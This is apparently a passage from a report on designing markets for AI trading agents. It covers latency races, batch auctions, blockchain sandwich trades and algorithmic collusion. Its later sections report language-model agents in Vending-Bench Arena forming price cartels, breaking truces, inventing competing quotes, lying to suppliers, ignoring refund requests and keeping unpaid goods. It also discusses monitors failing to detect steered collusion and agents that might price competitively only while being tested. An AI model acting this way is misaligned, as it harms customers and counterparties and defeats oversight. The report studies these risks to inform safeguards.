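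Firms could also exploit random delays inside the exchange. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly after the first loser's but got through its systems sooner. A firm could therefore improve its chance of winning by sending copies of an order through several entry points. Aquilina and colleagues saw no sign of this, probably because the exchange would easily notice. The risk of being caught would not deter a learning agent unless someone built the penalty into its reward.

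Language-model agents are far too slow for these races. When news arrives, faster programs can trade against any order an agent has left in a continuous book before the agent can cancel it, so its operator would lose money even if all its forecasts were sound.

### Trading in batches

Budish and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions as the remedy. The venue divides the day into short intervals, such as one second. Traders send the same kinds of order as before and can cancel them until the interval ends. The venue then matches all the orders at once at a single price, publishes the result and carries unfilled orders into the next batch.

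In the earlier example, suppose the news arrives halfway through a one-second interval. The dealer has half a second to cancel, and it no longer matters whose message arrives first. A trader who is one millisecond faster than the dealer has an advantage only if the news arrives in the last millisecond of the interval, which happens one time in a thousand.

Suppose it does, and the nine rivals get their orders in while the dealer's cancellation misses the batch. A bid of $100.05 no longer secures the shares, because another rival can bid $100.06. Each rival profits at any price below $100.55, so they bid the price up to $100.54 or $100.55. The dealer sells at that price, so it loses at most $1 instead of $50. If only one rival were fast enough, it could still buy at $100.05, but if that happens once in a thousand times, the dealer's $50 loss averages out to 5 cents.

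The right batch length depends on how much the traders differ in speed. If one trader is faster by δ and the interval between auctions is τ, the advantage matters for a fraction δ/τ of news. One second is ample for professional traders who differ by a few milliseconds, but too short for language-model agents. Suppose one agent needs two seconds to respond and another needs six. In one-second batches, the slower agent's old price stays exposed for several auctions. In one-minute batches, the four-second difference matters for about 7% of news. A contest organiser can easily accept a minute between auctions, but a stock exchange probably cannot.

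### Objections to batches

Inverso and colleagues argue that batch auctions make price discovery less continuous than it is in an order book. A trader who wants to hedge a position has to wait for the next auction, even if only for a second, while the price moves on other venues. Connected markets might also have to run their auctions at the same time, which would take a great deal of coordination.

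Deadlines also give traders a reason to order late. In the Trading Agent Competition of 2000, programs assembled holiday trips by bidding in many auctions at once, and most designers found that their programs did better by delaying all serious bidding until the end of the game, according to *Decision-Theoretic Bidding Based on Learned Density Models in Simultaneous, Interacting Auctions* (2011). A market with one-second batches has 23,400 deadlines in an American trading day. Traders who wait until the last millisecond can use the latest news, so a fast connection still has some value, but much less than in a continuous book because late traders have to outbid one another.

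The main obstacle to batch auctions may be commercial. *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions* (Budish, 2023) reports that competition has pushed American stock exchanges' fees down to about a hundredth of a cent per share on each side of a trade, but that they earn more than $1 billion a year from selling fast connections and data. Budish's model with Robin Lee and John Shim predicts that the first exchange to adopt batches would attract traders and profit, but that its competitors would then copy it and all of them would lose the income from speed. Each exchange can foresee this, so none may switch unless a regulator pushes them to. Budish is the leading advocate of batches and the model supports his case, but it does explain why few exchanges have adopted a cheap remedy. A new venue for AI agents has no such income to protect and little reason to start with a continuous book.

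### The program that waited

Trading programs can profit from patience as well as speed. In 1990 and 1991 the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, held a tournament for programs that acted as buyers and sellers. The organisers divided $10,000 among the entrants in proportion to their trading profits, so entrants had little reason to gamble. Each trading period alternated between two steps. First, all the programs could post bids and offers at the same time. Then the program with the best bid or the one with the best offer could accept the other's price.

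Todd Kaplan's winning entry did nothing most of the time. *BSE* (2018), a guide to a simulated stock exchange that includes a version of the program, describes it as "lurking in the background" until the best bid and offer were close together or trading was about to end. Then it took the deal. In *Characterizing effective trading strategies* (1994), Rust, Miller and Palmer compared the 30 entries and found that simple rules of thumb like this one did significantly better than programs that forecast prices statistically.

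Waiting worked because posting a price reveals information to other traders. Suppose a crate of apples is worth £25 to a buyer who does not know what sellers will accept. If the buyer opens with a bid of £24, it may get the crate at once and gain £1. If it waits, other programs may haggle until the best bid is £20 and the best offer is £21. The buyer can then take that offer and gain £4, relying on the price the others found. Gerald Tesauro and Rajarshi Das, computer scientists at IBM, therefore classed waiting as a parasite strategy.

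Kaplan's strategy depends on other traders to narrow the gap between bids and offers. Miller, Palmer and Rust report that with a mixed field of programs, prices typically converged to the competitive level and traders realised nearly 100% of the possible gains from trade. Later experiments let profitable strategies become more common, as they would if operators copied the winner. Kaplan's strategy did best while the field was evenly mixed, but once its copies were the majority, the market became much less efficient, and the result was a cycle of ups and downs, according to *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009). When every trader waits for the gap to narrow, it stays wide, and trades that should have happened are left to a rush at the close.

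The tournament's near-perfect efficiency therefore depended on its entrants as much as on its rules. A designer who tests a matching rule on a varied initial group of agents will overestimate how well it works, because the agents will not stay varied if their operators can copy a winner overnight. William Walsh and colleagues later analysed markets with three strategies, including Kaplan's, and found that the mix traders settled on depended on the starting mix. A small improvement to one of the other strategies made it win from most starting points.

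A better test measures the market after the traders have finished adapting. Steve Phelps and colleagues did this for three strategies, none of them Kaplan's. An auction that collected orders and matched them together was 100% efficient at all three points where the traders might settle. Continuous trading had one such point, with an efficiency of 98%. According to *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design*, the difference is small enough that it could justify the New York Stock Exchange's choice of continuous trading, which handles more trades and handles them sooner. Collecting sealed orders has a specific advantage against Kaplan's strategy, because there is no haggling to watch. An exchange that prefers an open book can close it at a random time, which at least stops programs from waiting for the last moment.

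### Smaller price steps and learning dealers

Every venue also sets a minimum price step, called the tick size. If the tick is one cent, a dealer willing to sell at $100.043 has to offer $100.05. Other dealers do the same, and the one whose order is first in the queue gets the trade, so a large tick creates another race, for a place at the front. If the tick is very small, a program can get ahead of a patient trader by improving the price by a hundredth of a cent, which gives patient traders less reason to post offers. Between these extremes, economists usually expect a smaller tick to help investors, because dealers can undercut each other by smaller amounts.

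This expectation can fail when the traders are learning agents. HEC Paris' *AI Trading Algorithms Can Make Markets Less Competitive* summarises a simulation by Jean-Edouard Colliard, Thierry Foucault and Stefano Lovo in which learning agents act as dealers and each investor buys from the cheapest dealer. The benchmark is the Glosten-Milgrom price, at which a dealer facing some better-informed customers breaks even on average.

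Suppose a share will be worth either $4 or nothing, with equal probability. One customer in five knows which, and buys only if it is $4. The others buy half the time in either case. The chance that a customer buys is then 60% if the share is worth $4 and 40% if it is worthless. A share that sells therefore has a 60% chance of being worth $4, so a dealer breaks even by charging 0.6 × $4 = $2.40 and would lose money by charging the average value of $2.

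Competition should push prices down to the break-even level. In the simulations, prices fell at first but then stalled, sometimes at almost twice that level, even after about a million trades. The dealers learned to charge more when customers were more likely to be informed. But they didn't learn that undercutting each other was profitable, because the profit from any one sale depended so much on luck. They stopped experimenting too soon and settled on prices that only looked best. The researchers think competitive prices might take billions of trades to learn, by which time a real market would have changed.

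Cutting the price step sometimes made this worse and widened the gap between buying and selling prices. Suppose a dealer chooses among 20 prices one cent apart and tries each 50,000 times in a million trades. With half-cent steps, there are 40 prices and 25,000 trials of each, so the random error in the dealer's estimate of what a price earns rises by a factor of √2, or about 41%. The dealer is therefore less likely to recognise the better price that the smaller step makes available.

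In 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted such a cut in the minimum price step, from one cent to half a cent, for shares whose average gap between the best bid and offer is at most 1.5 cents. Choosing these shares should limit the problem. The one-cent step itself often keeps their gap from narrowing, and they tend to trade heavily, which gives learning dealers more practice. Most professional dealers also start from models of the market instead of trying prices blindly. The cut will therefore probably narrow the gap in most of the chosen shares. Extending it to rarely traded shares would be riskier, since the simulated dealers were least competitive in situations they seldom met.

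Adding dealers was a more reliable remedy in the simulations. With more rivals, the gain from undercutting was clearer and prices moved towards the benchmark. But dealers raised prices quickly when their profits came under pressure and lowered them slowly when conditions improved, so a venue that measures only the average gap between prices and the benchmark in calm weeks may underestimate the cost.

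### Transaction ordering on blockchains

An ordinary exchange promises to handle orders in a published sequence. On many blockchains, proposed trades wait in a public pool until a computer's operator adds a group of them, called a block, to the shared record. That operator can see all the waiting trades, choose which to include and in what order, and add its own. Computer scientists call the most that can be earned from this power "maximal extractable value".

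On many blockchain exchanges, customers trade with a reserve of two assets instead of through an order book. A formula sets the price by keeping the product of the two amounts constant. Suppose the reserve holds 1,000 tokens and $100,000, so the product is 100 million and a token costs about $100. Ignoring fees, a customer who pays in $10,000 raises the reserve's cash to $110,000. To keep the product constant, the reserve must then hold 909.1 tokens, so the customer receives 90.9.

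The operator sees this order and surrounds it with two trades:

1. The operator buys first with $10,000 and receives the 90.9 tokens.
2. The customer's $10,000 now buys only 75.8 tokens, because the price has risen.
3. The operator sells the 90.9 tokens back for $11,803.

The operator has made $1,803 without any risk, and the customer has 17% fewer tokens. Traders call this a sandwich. Customers can protect themselves by setting a limit. If the order requires at least 90 tokens, the operator can make at most about $110. An agent that trades at any price because its instructions mention no limit is especially vulnerable.

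Sandwiches and latency races can both occur on a venue whose software works perfectly, so proving a matching engine correct would not reveal them.

Handling trades in order of arrival would take away the operator's discretion, but traders would again compete on speed. In 2023, Matheus Ferreira and David Parkes proposed a rule that lets anyone check afterwards whether the operator followed it. When the price is above where the block started, the next trade must be a sale if any are waiting, and when it is below, the next must be a purchase. In the example, the operator's purchase raises the price, so the operator's sale has to come next. The two trades cancel out, and the customer then buys 90.9 tokens, the same number as if the operator had not traded.

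The rule guarantees that each customer either gets a price at least as good as if theirs had been the only trade in the block, or gets a worse one from which the operator gains nothing. But Ferreira and Parkes also proved that, under any sequencing rule, the operator can make a riskless profit from some sets of trades. A batch auction sets a single price for the whole block, which makes the sequence inside it irrelevant, though the operator could still leave out a competitor's order.

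### Strategies and warning signs

| Matching rule | Strategy it invites | Sign that a venue would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous trading, earliest order first | Racing to take or cancel out-of-date offers | Failed orders and failed cancellations within microseconds of a trade |
| Open book with a fixed closing time | Waiting for others to find the price | Few early offers, and a rush of trades at the close |
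| Frequent batches | Holding orders back for the latest news | Orders bunched in the last milliseconds of each interval |
| Large price step | Racing for the front of the queue | Long queues at the best price, and a burst of orders whenever a new price opens |
| Very small price step | Stepping ahead of others by a trivial amount | Repeated improvements of a single step, often cancelled soon after |
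| Small price step with learning dealers | Settling on high prices after too few trials | A gap that stays the same or widens after the step is cut |
| Operator chooses the sequence | Sandwiching customers' trades | Linked accounts that buy just before a customer and sell just after |

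## Preventing collusion that needs no messages

The learning dealers in Colliard, Foucault and Lovo's simulation kept their prices well above the competitive level without exchanging messages. People find this difficult, so human cartels usually have to meet, phone or write to each other, and investigators look for the emails. When the sellers are programs, a venue may face the same high prices but find no messages. It then has to look for evidence in prices and profits, and change the rules that keep prices high.

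### The profit-gain index

Economists measure this kind of collusion by the share of a cartel's extra profit that the sellers capture. The index is

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^{N}}{\pi^{M} - \pi^{N}}$$

where π̄ is the average seller's actual profit. The profit with the superscript *N* is what each seller earns under competition, when all of them do the best they can given the others' prices. The one with the superscript *M* is what each would earn if they set prices together as a monopoly. An index of 0 means competition and 1 means a perfect cartel.

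Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, simulates a market with four sellers whose product costs $1 to make. For every 100 potential customers, each seller earns $8.15 at the competitive price of $1.33 and $20.11 at the monopoly price of $2.05. In one set of runs the sellers earned $17.65 each, so the index was

$$\Delta = \frac{17.65 - 8.15}{20.11 - 8.15} = 0.79$$

A low index does not prove that sellers are competing. If all four charge $3.00, most customers buy nothing, each seller earns about $3.40 and the index is −0.40, although customers are worse off than under a monopoly. The index therefore has to be read together with the price. It is mainly useful in simulations, because a real venue seldom knows its sellers' costs or what customers would have bought at other prices.

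### How two programs learn to keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, gave the problem its standard experiment. Two sellers set prices at the same time, over and over, using Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table that estimates the total future profit from charging each price in each situation. There are 15 possible prices, and a situation is the pair of prices from the previous period, so the table has 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. Every period goes as follows:

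1. The program looks up the entries for the last pair of prices.
2. It picks the price with the highest entry, or sometimes a random price. Random choices are common at first and become rarer.
3. Both prices take effect and the program receives its profit.
4. It updates the one entry it has just used.

The update is

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

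where *s* is the old situation, *a* the price charged, π the profit and *s*′ the new situation. The learning rate α sets how much one experience counts, and δ discounts future profit. Suppose an entry stands at $600, the program earns $34, and the best entry in the new situation is $650. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, the entry rises to 0.85 × 600 + 0.15 × (34 + 617.50), or about $608.

The table can come to contain threats that nobody programmed, because the new situation includes the price the program has just charged. With 100 potential customers, each of the two sellers earns $33.75 a period at the monopoly price of $1.93 and $22.30 at the competitive price of $1.47. A seller that cuts to $1.65 while the other stays at $1.93 earns about $41, a gain of about $7. If the cut leads to even one period of competitive pricing, the seller loses $11.45, more than it gained.

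Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of learning settings and stopped a session once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. At mid-range settings this took 850,000 periods on average. The index ended between 0.70 and 0.90 across the whole range of settings. When one program cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to their earlier prices.

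The high prices also mostly disappeared when threats could not work. Programs that could not remember the last prices earned little more than competitive profits. Lowering δ to 0.35 cut the index from over 0.80 to 0.16, and at that discount the losses from even a permanent price war would not exceed the $7 gain. These programs had learned their market well. In about half of the sessions at one typical setting, neither program could have earned more by changing its strategy, and in the rest they usually missed very little profit.

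### Two routes to collusion among traders

Traders collude differently from shops, because they profit from information and lose some of that profit when their own orders move the price. Suppose two speculators know that a share priced at $100 is worth $110, and each share bought raises the price by one cent. If they act as a cartel, each buys 250 shares, the price rises to $105 and each makes $1,250. If one buys 375 instead, the price rises to $106.25, and that speculator makes $1,406 while the other's profit falls to $938. If both compete, each buys about 333 shares and makes $1,111, and the price ends at $106.67. Collusion therefore also keeps the price further from what the share is worth.

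*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2024) puts Q-learning speculators into a market of this kind. A market maker sets the price, and other people trade at random for reasons unrelated to the share's value. The speculators see the price but not each other's orders. When random trading is light, a price of $106.25 reveals the extra 125 shares. The speculators learned to respond to such price moves by trading aggressively, which cut everyone's profits, and this threat kept them all cautious. The threat worked only when random trading was light and prices were fairly inefficient to begin with.

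If random orders routinely move the price by $10, nobody can detect an extra 125 shares, so the threat fails. The speculators' profits were still above the competitive level, because the programs had learned to undervalue aggressive orders. Suppose an aggressive order makes $1,100 on average, with luck adding or subtracting $5,000, and the program correctly values a cautious order at $1,000. After one loss of $3,900, a program with α = 0.15 lowers its estimate for the aggressive order from $1,100 to $350 (ignoring future profit). It then chooses the cautious order and rarely tries the other again, so the estimate stays wrong. A lucky gain raises the estimate to $1,850, but the program repeats the order and soon corrects the error. Since all the speculators make the same mistake, they all trade too little, and together they earn more than if each had learned correctly.

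Goldstein reports in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that collusion appeared when noise was low and when it was high, but not in between. In both cases, collusion made the market less liquid and its prices less informative.

Collusion sustained by threats and collusion caused by a learning error need different remedies, and some of these conflict. A threat works only if other programs soon notice aggressive trading, so a venue can weaken it by publishing trades later or in less detail. Admitting more speculators should also help, since Dou and colleagues find that this kind of collusion weakens as their number grows. But hiding information doesn't correct a learning error and may make it worse. To correct the error, programs need to experiment more or see what their other possible orders would have earned. In a quiet market, however, that information could also help them detect and punish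 aggressive trading.

A venue therefore has to find out which problem it has. It can run copies of the agents in a simulator, force one to trade aggressively for a period, and watch the others. If they retaliate and later return to cautious trading, the threat of retaliation is sustaining the collusion. If they carry on as before while the aggressive agent makes more money, they have probably failed to learn that aggressive trading is more profitable.

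### Bubbles built by planning agents

The speculators described so far react only to what has already happened. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes speculators that also predict how current trades will change future opportunities. The market includes trend followers, who buy because the price has risen, and arbitrageurs, who trade against mispricing but have limited means. After good news, the speculators buy together and push the price above what the asset is worth. They then sell together to profit from the trend followers, and the price falls back.

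A bubble is harder to coordinate than a high price. Once the bubble is large, each speculator would gain by selling before the others. If no large bubble forms, the others have little way to punish whoever spoiled it. The programs still managed to coordinate without communicating, by following rules that combine several price triggers. The bubbles were most destabilising when trend following was strong.

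A designer who looks only at trading costs could miss the harm, which is volatile prices and losses for the trend followers. The mix of agents also matters because a venue that attracts many agents trained to chase price trends gives planning agents buyers.

### Language models as sellers

Language-model agents can keep prices high with almost no practice. Lee gave four sellers the same short instruction to maximise long-run profit. Each seller also saw a table of the last 20 rounds and a brief note it had written to itself, but could not send messages. Each ran on the cheapest model from one of four developers (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano or DeepSeek Flash). Lee ran every combination 20 times for 200 rounds and measured the last 50.

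| Sellers | Profit-gain index | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | $1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | $2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | $1.51 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | $2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | $2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | $1.82 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | $1.56 |
| One of each | 0.02 | $1.41 |

The GPT sellers' prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled, so their negative index does not indicate competition. The other models' prices depended heavily on their opening prices. Every Gemini seller opened at $3.00 and every Claude seller at $2.50. Prices fell for about 30 rounds, and then both models almost stopped adjusting them. But in four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the price stayed at $3.00.

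Calvano's programs punished price cuts, but these models rarely responded to them. After round 30, a Gemini seller that had just been undercut lowered its own price in the next round only 22% of the time, and a Claude seller 18%. The high prices seem to rest more on inertia than on the threat of retaliation. Lee calculates that a seller that cut its price to $1.50 while the other three stayed at $2.05 would raise its profit from about $20 to $34 per 100 customers. A more aggressive agent could probably disrupt the high prices in many of these markets, at least until its rivals reacted.

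DeepSeek took slight advantage of this opportunity. In markets shared with Gemini, it charged $1.79 on average to Gemini's $1.85, and its sellers had an index of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for Gemini's. Gemini had kept the price up, but DeepSeek made more money from it. An exchange that looks for the cause of high prices among its most profitable sellers may find only agents that went along with them.

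### Telling agents not to collude

An obvious remedy is to forbid collusion in the rulebook or the agent's instructions. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (Riemer et al., 2026) tests this with two sellers running on a small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price was $1.93.

| Instruction | Average price | Profit-gain index |
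|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | $1.67 | 0.44 |
| Maximise profit and avoid collusion | $1.90 | 0.19 |
| The same, with Wikipedia's definition of a cartel | $2.07 | 0.01 |

With the longest instruction, customers paid more than a monopoly would have charged and the sellers lost profit by overpricing, although the index alone made it look as if collusion had almost disappeared. Riemer and colleagues think the extra text made a weak model less rational. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed such instructions better. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) also finds that language models respond to a simple request to avoid collusion, which Q-learning programs cannot read.

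Harmless-looking wording in a prompt can also affect prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer in which language models reached high prices without any instruction to collude, and small changes to the prompt substantially changed how high those prices were. A venue that does not write its participants' prompts has little control over this.

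Reading the agents' reasoning did not help much either. Riemer and colleagues raised the index from 0.01 to 0.78 by altering the model's internal activity. Another model read the written reasoning and estimated how likely it was to be collusive, but its estimates stayed between 32% and 34%. A panel of seven judge models did no better at detecting the change. Reasoning logs seem to be poor evidence of silent collusion, although they can reveal a deleted test in a programming session.

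Fines have a mixed record. When Riemer and colleagues added another language model as a warden that could fine the sellers, the index was 0.39, not clearly different from 0.44 without the warden. Lee reports that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues studied a market where firms choose quantities instead of prices, and found that outside enforcement reduced collusion but a written prohibition alone did not.

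### Long training, identical programs and simple markets

Sceptics have long objected that programs need too much training to learn to collude in practice. At one price a day, 850,000 periods would take more than 2,300 years, although at one price a second they would take about ten days. An operator can also train a program in a simulator first. The objection is much weaker for language models, which start with a great deal of knowledge about markets. Lee's all-Claude markets settled on a price within 10 to 15 rounds.

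Another objection, that programs coordinate easily only with copies of themselves, has only partial support. Mixing different models sometimes weakens collusion, but an exchange cannot count on it. Lee's mixed markets had an average index of 0.31, compared with 0.40 for single-model markets, but the difference could be due to chance. The market with one of each model was much more competitive than the single-model average. This was the only effect of mixing that remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests, and only on one of the two tests Lee used. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* finds that differences between agents weaken collusion in general, but that mixing large and small models does not, because the small model follows the large one's price.

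A stronger objection is that results depend on the market and the algorithm. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested seven standard learning programs in a market where the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Of the 28 pairings, 25 ended at competitive prices after ten million periods, and two of the three exceptions involved the same algorithm. In Calvano's market the products differ, so undercutting wins only some of the customers and is less tempting. Other researchers, including Abada and Lambin, have shown that apparent collusion can arise because the algorithms experiment too little. Designers should therefore not assume that every learning agent will collude.

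Goldstein argues that simulations of AI traders carry over well to real markets because programs, unlike human subjects, don't act differently when they are in a laboratory. That is true of Q-learning programs, but the simulated market may still not resemble a real one, where firms enter and leave, costs change and rivals update their software.

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, which Assad and colleagues studied. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that margins rose by roughly 36% in local markets with two or three competitors after stations adopted pricing software. Lee notes that in markets with two stations, margins rose only once both had adopted it. If the software had only helped a station predict demand, a single adopter should have benefited too. The stations did not use language models, and petrol prices are unusually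 easy for rivals to watch.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" and asks how there can be "secret agreements without agreements". Whether traders agreed matters for deciding if anyone has broken the law, but it matters less to an exchange that wants accurate prices, since traders who hold back their orders make prices less accurate either way.

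### Auction formats and feedback

Chen and colleagues cite evidence that auction formats and platform rules change whether algorithms collude. For auctions, they cite Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz, who in 2022 compared Q-learning bidders in first-price and second-price auctions. The bidders learned to bid well below the object's value in first-price auctions but not in second-price ones.

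Suppose an object is worth £50 to each of two programs and both bid £10. Under the first-price rule, the cheapest way to beat £10 is to bid £11. Even when the programs compete, their bids rise in small steps, which gives them many chances to settle on low bids again. Under the second-price rule, a program that bids £50 against £10 still pays only £10, so it saves nothing by bidding just above its rival.

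Banchio and Skrzypacz also found that first-price auctions became more competitive when the auctioneer told bidders the lowest bid that would have won. A program that bids £10 and loses normally learns only that £10 was too low. If it also learns that £12 was the lowest bid that would have won, it can work out what every other bid would have earned. Results from Bichler and colleagues suggest that such information can make learning much faster. Pairs of programs that could calculate the profit from every possible price became competitive within 10,000 periods, while pairs that learned only from their own profits took a median of 600,000.

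With language models, some information has the opposite effect. In experiments by Bichler and colleagues, agents that saw the full history of rivals' prices and set a new price every period could keep prices high. A sensible compromise is to publish what would have won but not who bid what, though nobody has yet shown that this works with language models.

### Rankings on a platform

An online marketplace can make price cuts more profitable by showing cheaper sellers to more customers. Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest examined such rules in 2023, in theory and with Q-learning sellers. In theory, giving more exposure to sellers that cut their prices can be enough to defeat collusion even among very patient sellers. With the Q-learning sellers, the platform sometimes needed a rule that also considered past prices and treated sellers differently.

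Sellers can collude without messages by taking turns. Suppose the marketplace gives its top position to the cheapest seller, and two sellers charge $1.90. One can drop to $1.89 this week and the other next week, so each gets half the sales and neither starts a price war. If a seller that makes a real price cut keeps the top position for some time, even if a rival later offers a similar price, sellers no longer gain by waiting for a turn. This rule is somewhat unfair to newcomers, who may offer the same deal and get a worse position.

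### How often prices may change

A price freeze gives a seller longer to profit from a cut before anyone can respond. In Calvano's market, the best cut gains *g* = $7.40 a period and a price war costs *l* = $11.45 a period. If prices can change only every *m* periods, even a permanent price war deters the cut only when

$$\delta^{m} \ge \frac{g}{g+l} \approx 0.39$$

At δ = 0.95, the threat works only for freezes of up to 18 periods. But a firm that discounts profits by 5% a year, instead of 5% a period, would be deterred by the threat even if prices were frozen for 18 years. A freeze also fails against a learning agent that counts each price decision as one step, because δ then applies per decision, no matter how much time passes between decisions. The freeze only makes the agent take longer to learn in the live market.

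The experiments are more encouraging. Bichler and colleagues found that language-model agents moved towards competitive prices when they updated their strategy only every 25 or 50 periods. The slower updates may not have been the cause, because these agents also saw summaries instead of full histories and assigned probabilities to a range of prices instead of choosing a single price.

The case for giving all sellers the same timetable is stronger. According to Lee, Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay found that prices rise for everyone when some sellers have faster pricing technology than others. A marketplace that lets every seller change prices only at noon each day removes that difference. The rule also stops sellers from correcting an obvious mistake until the next day, so it would need an exception for errors.

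### Certifying agents before entry

Riemer and colleagues want agents to pass a test of their pricing behaviour before they make market decisions. Their experiments suggest that a developer could produce an agent that passes. By adjusting the small DeepSeek model's internal activity, they lowered its average price to $1.49 and its index to 0.01. Similar adjustments worked at other price scales and in another model family.

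They propose that examiners keep the test scenarios private, replace them often and judge agents by prices and profits, not by the reasons the agents give. Each agent should also face varied opponents, including copies of itself. Lee's results support varying the opponents. Claude sellers had an index of 0.79 when they competed only with each other but 0.16 in markets with one of each model, so the choice of opponents could decide whether Claude passed.

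The certificate would cover one version of the model with one set of instructions, and a change to either would void it. This is reasonable given how much wording matters, but it would burden small developers, who may edit their prompts every week. A venue could reduce that burden by running the test automatically whenever an operator submits a new version.

An agent might also recognise the test and price competitively only while it lasts, as Volkswagen's diesel cars reduced their emissions only under test conditions. Riemer and colleagues suggest looking for signs of such recognition in the model's internal activity, since its written reasoning may not show any. Many operators rent their models and cannot give a venue access to that activity, so a certificate for their agents would have to be based on behaviour alone. The test should then set a maximum price as well as a maximum index,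 or the sellers that charged $2.07 after reading the definition of a cartel would pass.

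## Governing messages, promises and deception between agents

Selling agents that can message each other can keep prices high by agreeing on a price, which is quicker than learning each other's habits. Agents can also use messages to send invented quotes and make promises they don't intend to keep. But blocking all messages would stop a buyer's agent from asking whether a bicycle is still for sale. Most venues will therefore have to decide which messages to allow, which promises to enforce and which claims to check.

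### The rules of Vending-Bench Arena

Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI models run businesses, publishes excerpts from messages that agents send their rivals in a simulated market called Vending-Bench Arena. The Arena extends the single-player test described in *Vending-Bench 2* by having several agents run vending machines at the same location. In the single-player test, an agent runs a vending machine in San Francisco for one simulated year. It searches for suppliers online, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try bait-and-switch tactics, and unhappy customers demand refunds.

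| Question | Rule in the Arena |
|---|---|
| What does an agent own? | $500, one machine and storage space, for which it pays $2 a day |
| What does it know about rivals? | Their email addresses, under human names, but not which model is behind each name |
| What may it send? | Emails to suppliers, customers, rivals and management, and goods or money in trades with rivals |
| What is its score? | Its own bank balance at the end of the year |
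| Who enforces promises? | Nobody |

Agents could complain to management by email, but management never intervened. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) quotes the automatic reply that the report "has been received and may or may not be acted upon".

Under these rules, honesty costs an agent money and earns it nothing. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds over six games, and in one game it reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money because there was no clear penalty. But refunds were a small expense. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds, about $109 a game, and TechRepublic reports that it still won.

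### Cartels and broken truces

Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, retells an episode from TechCrunch's report in which Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol played against Moonshot's Kimi K3. All three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that none of them sell below $2.15. The others agreed, but Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight.

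The truce broke because undercutting was more profitable in the short run. Suppose the three machines sell 30 bottles a day between them and customers always choose the cheapest. An agent that keeps to the agreement sells ten bottles and makes 10 × $0.65 = $6.50. An agent that undercuts by a cent sells all 30 and makes $19.20. If the others match its price the next day, it makes $6.40, so it has given up ten cents a day for a one-day gain of $12.70. Only the prospect of a longer price war would give it a reason not to undercut.

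When Opus did match the $2.14, Sol reported it to management and demanded a fine or disqualification. If management had acted on complaints without checking what the broken promise was about, it would have been enforcing the cartel's agreement for its members. Customers gain when sellers break an agreement to keep prices up, so a venue should enforce promises to deliver goods but not promises about prices.

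Opus 5 was the least reliable partner of the three. Over all the games it broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi. It turned down one price floor as a breach of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. It later told Sol that it had changed its mind, but its recorded reasoning included a plan to offer cooperation and undercut Sol on the most profitable products. It also sold stock to rivals at a discount on condition that they charged retail prices it set.

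Many, but not all, of Anthropic's models in the Arena have made price agreements. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel, and Andon Labs has published results for most later models.

| Model | Agreements on prices | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Formed a cartel | Lied to suppliers and about refunds |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Joined cartels, but less often | None found |
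| Claude Fable 5 | Started every cartel in five games | Invented a competing quote |
| Claude Opus 5 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six games | Invented competing quotes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | None in four games | Invented competing quotes |
| GPT-5.5 | Accepted none in five games | Its quotes were real |
| GPT-6 Sol | None in four games | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
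| Grok 4.7 | None in four games | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and hid duplicate shipments |

Opus 4.8 had a tool for reporting unfair behaviour by other agents. In a passage quoted in Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it considered whether a rival might report it for collusion, decided that price coordination "isn't flagged as against rules here", and raised its main drinks prices by about 34%. When it declined to collude, it seemed to do so to avoid punishment. Both decisions depended on its reading of the rules, so a clear prohibition with a visible penalty might have stopped it from colluding.

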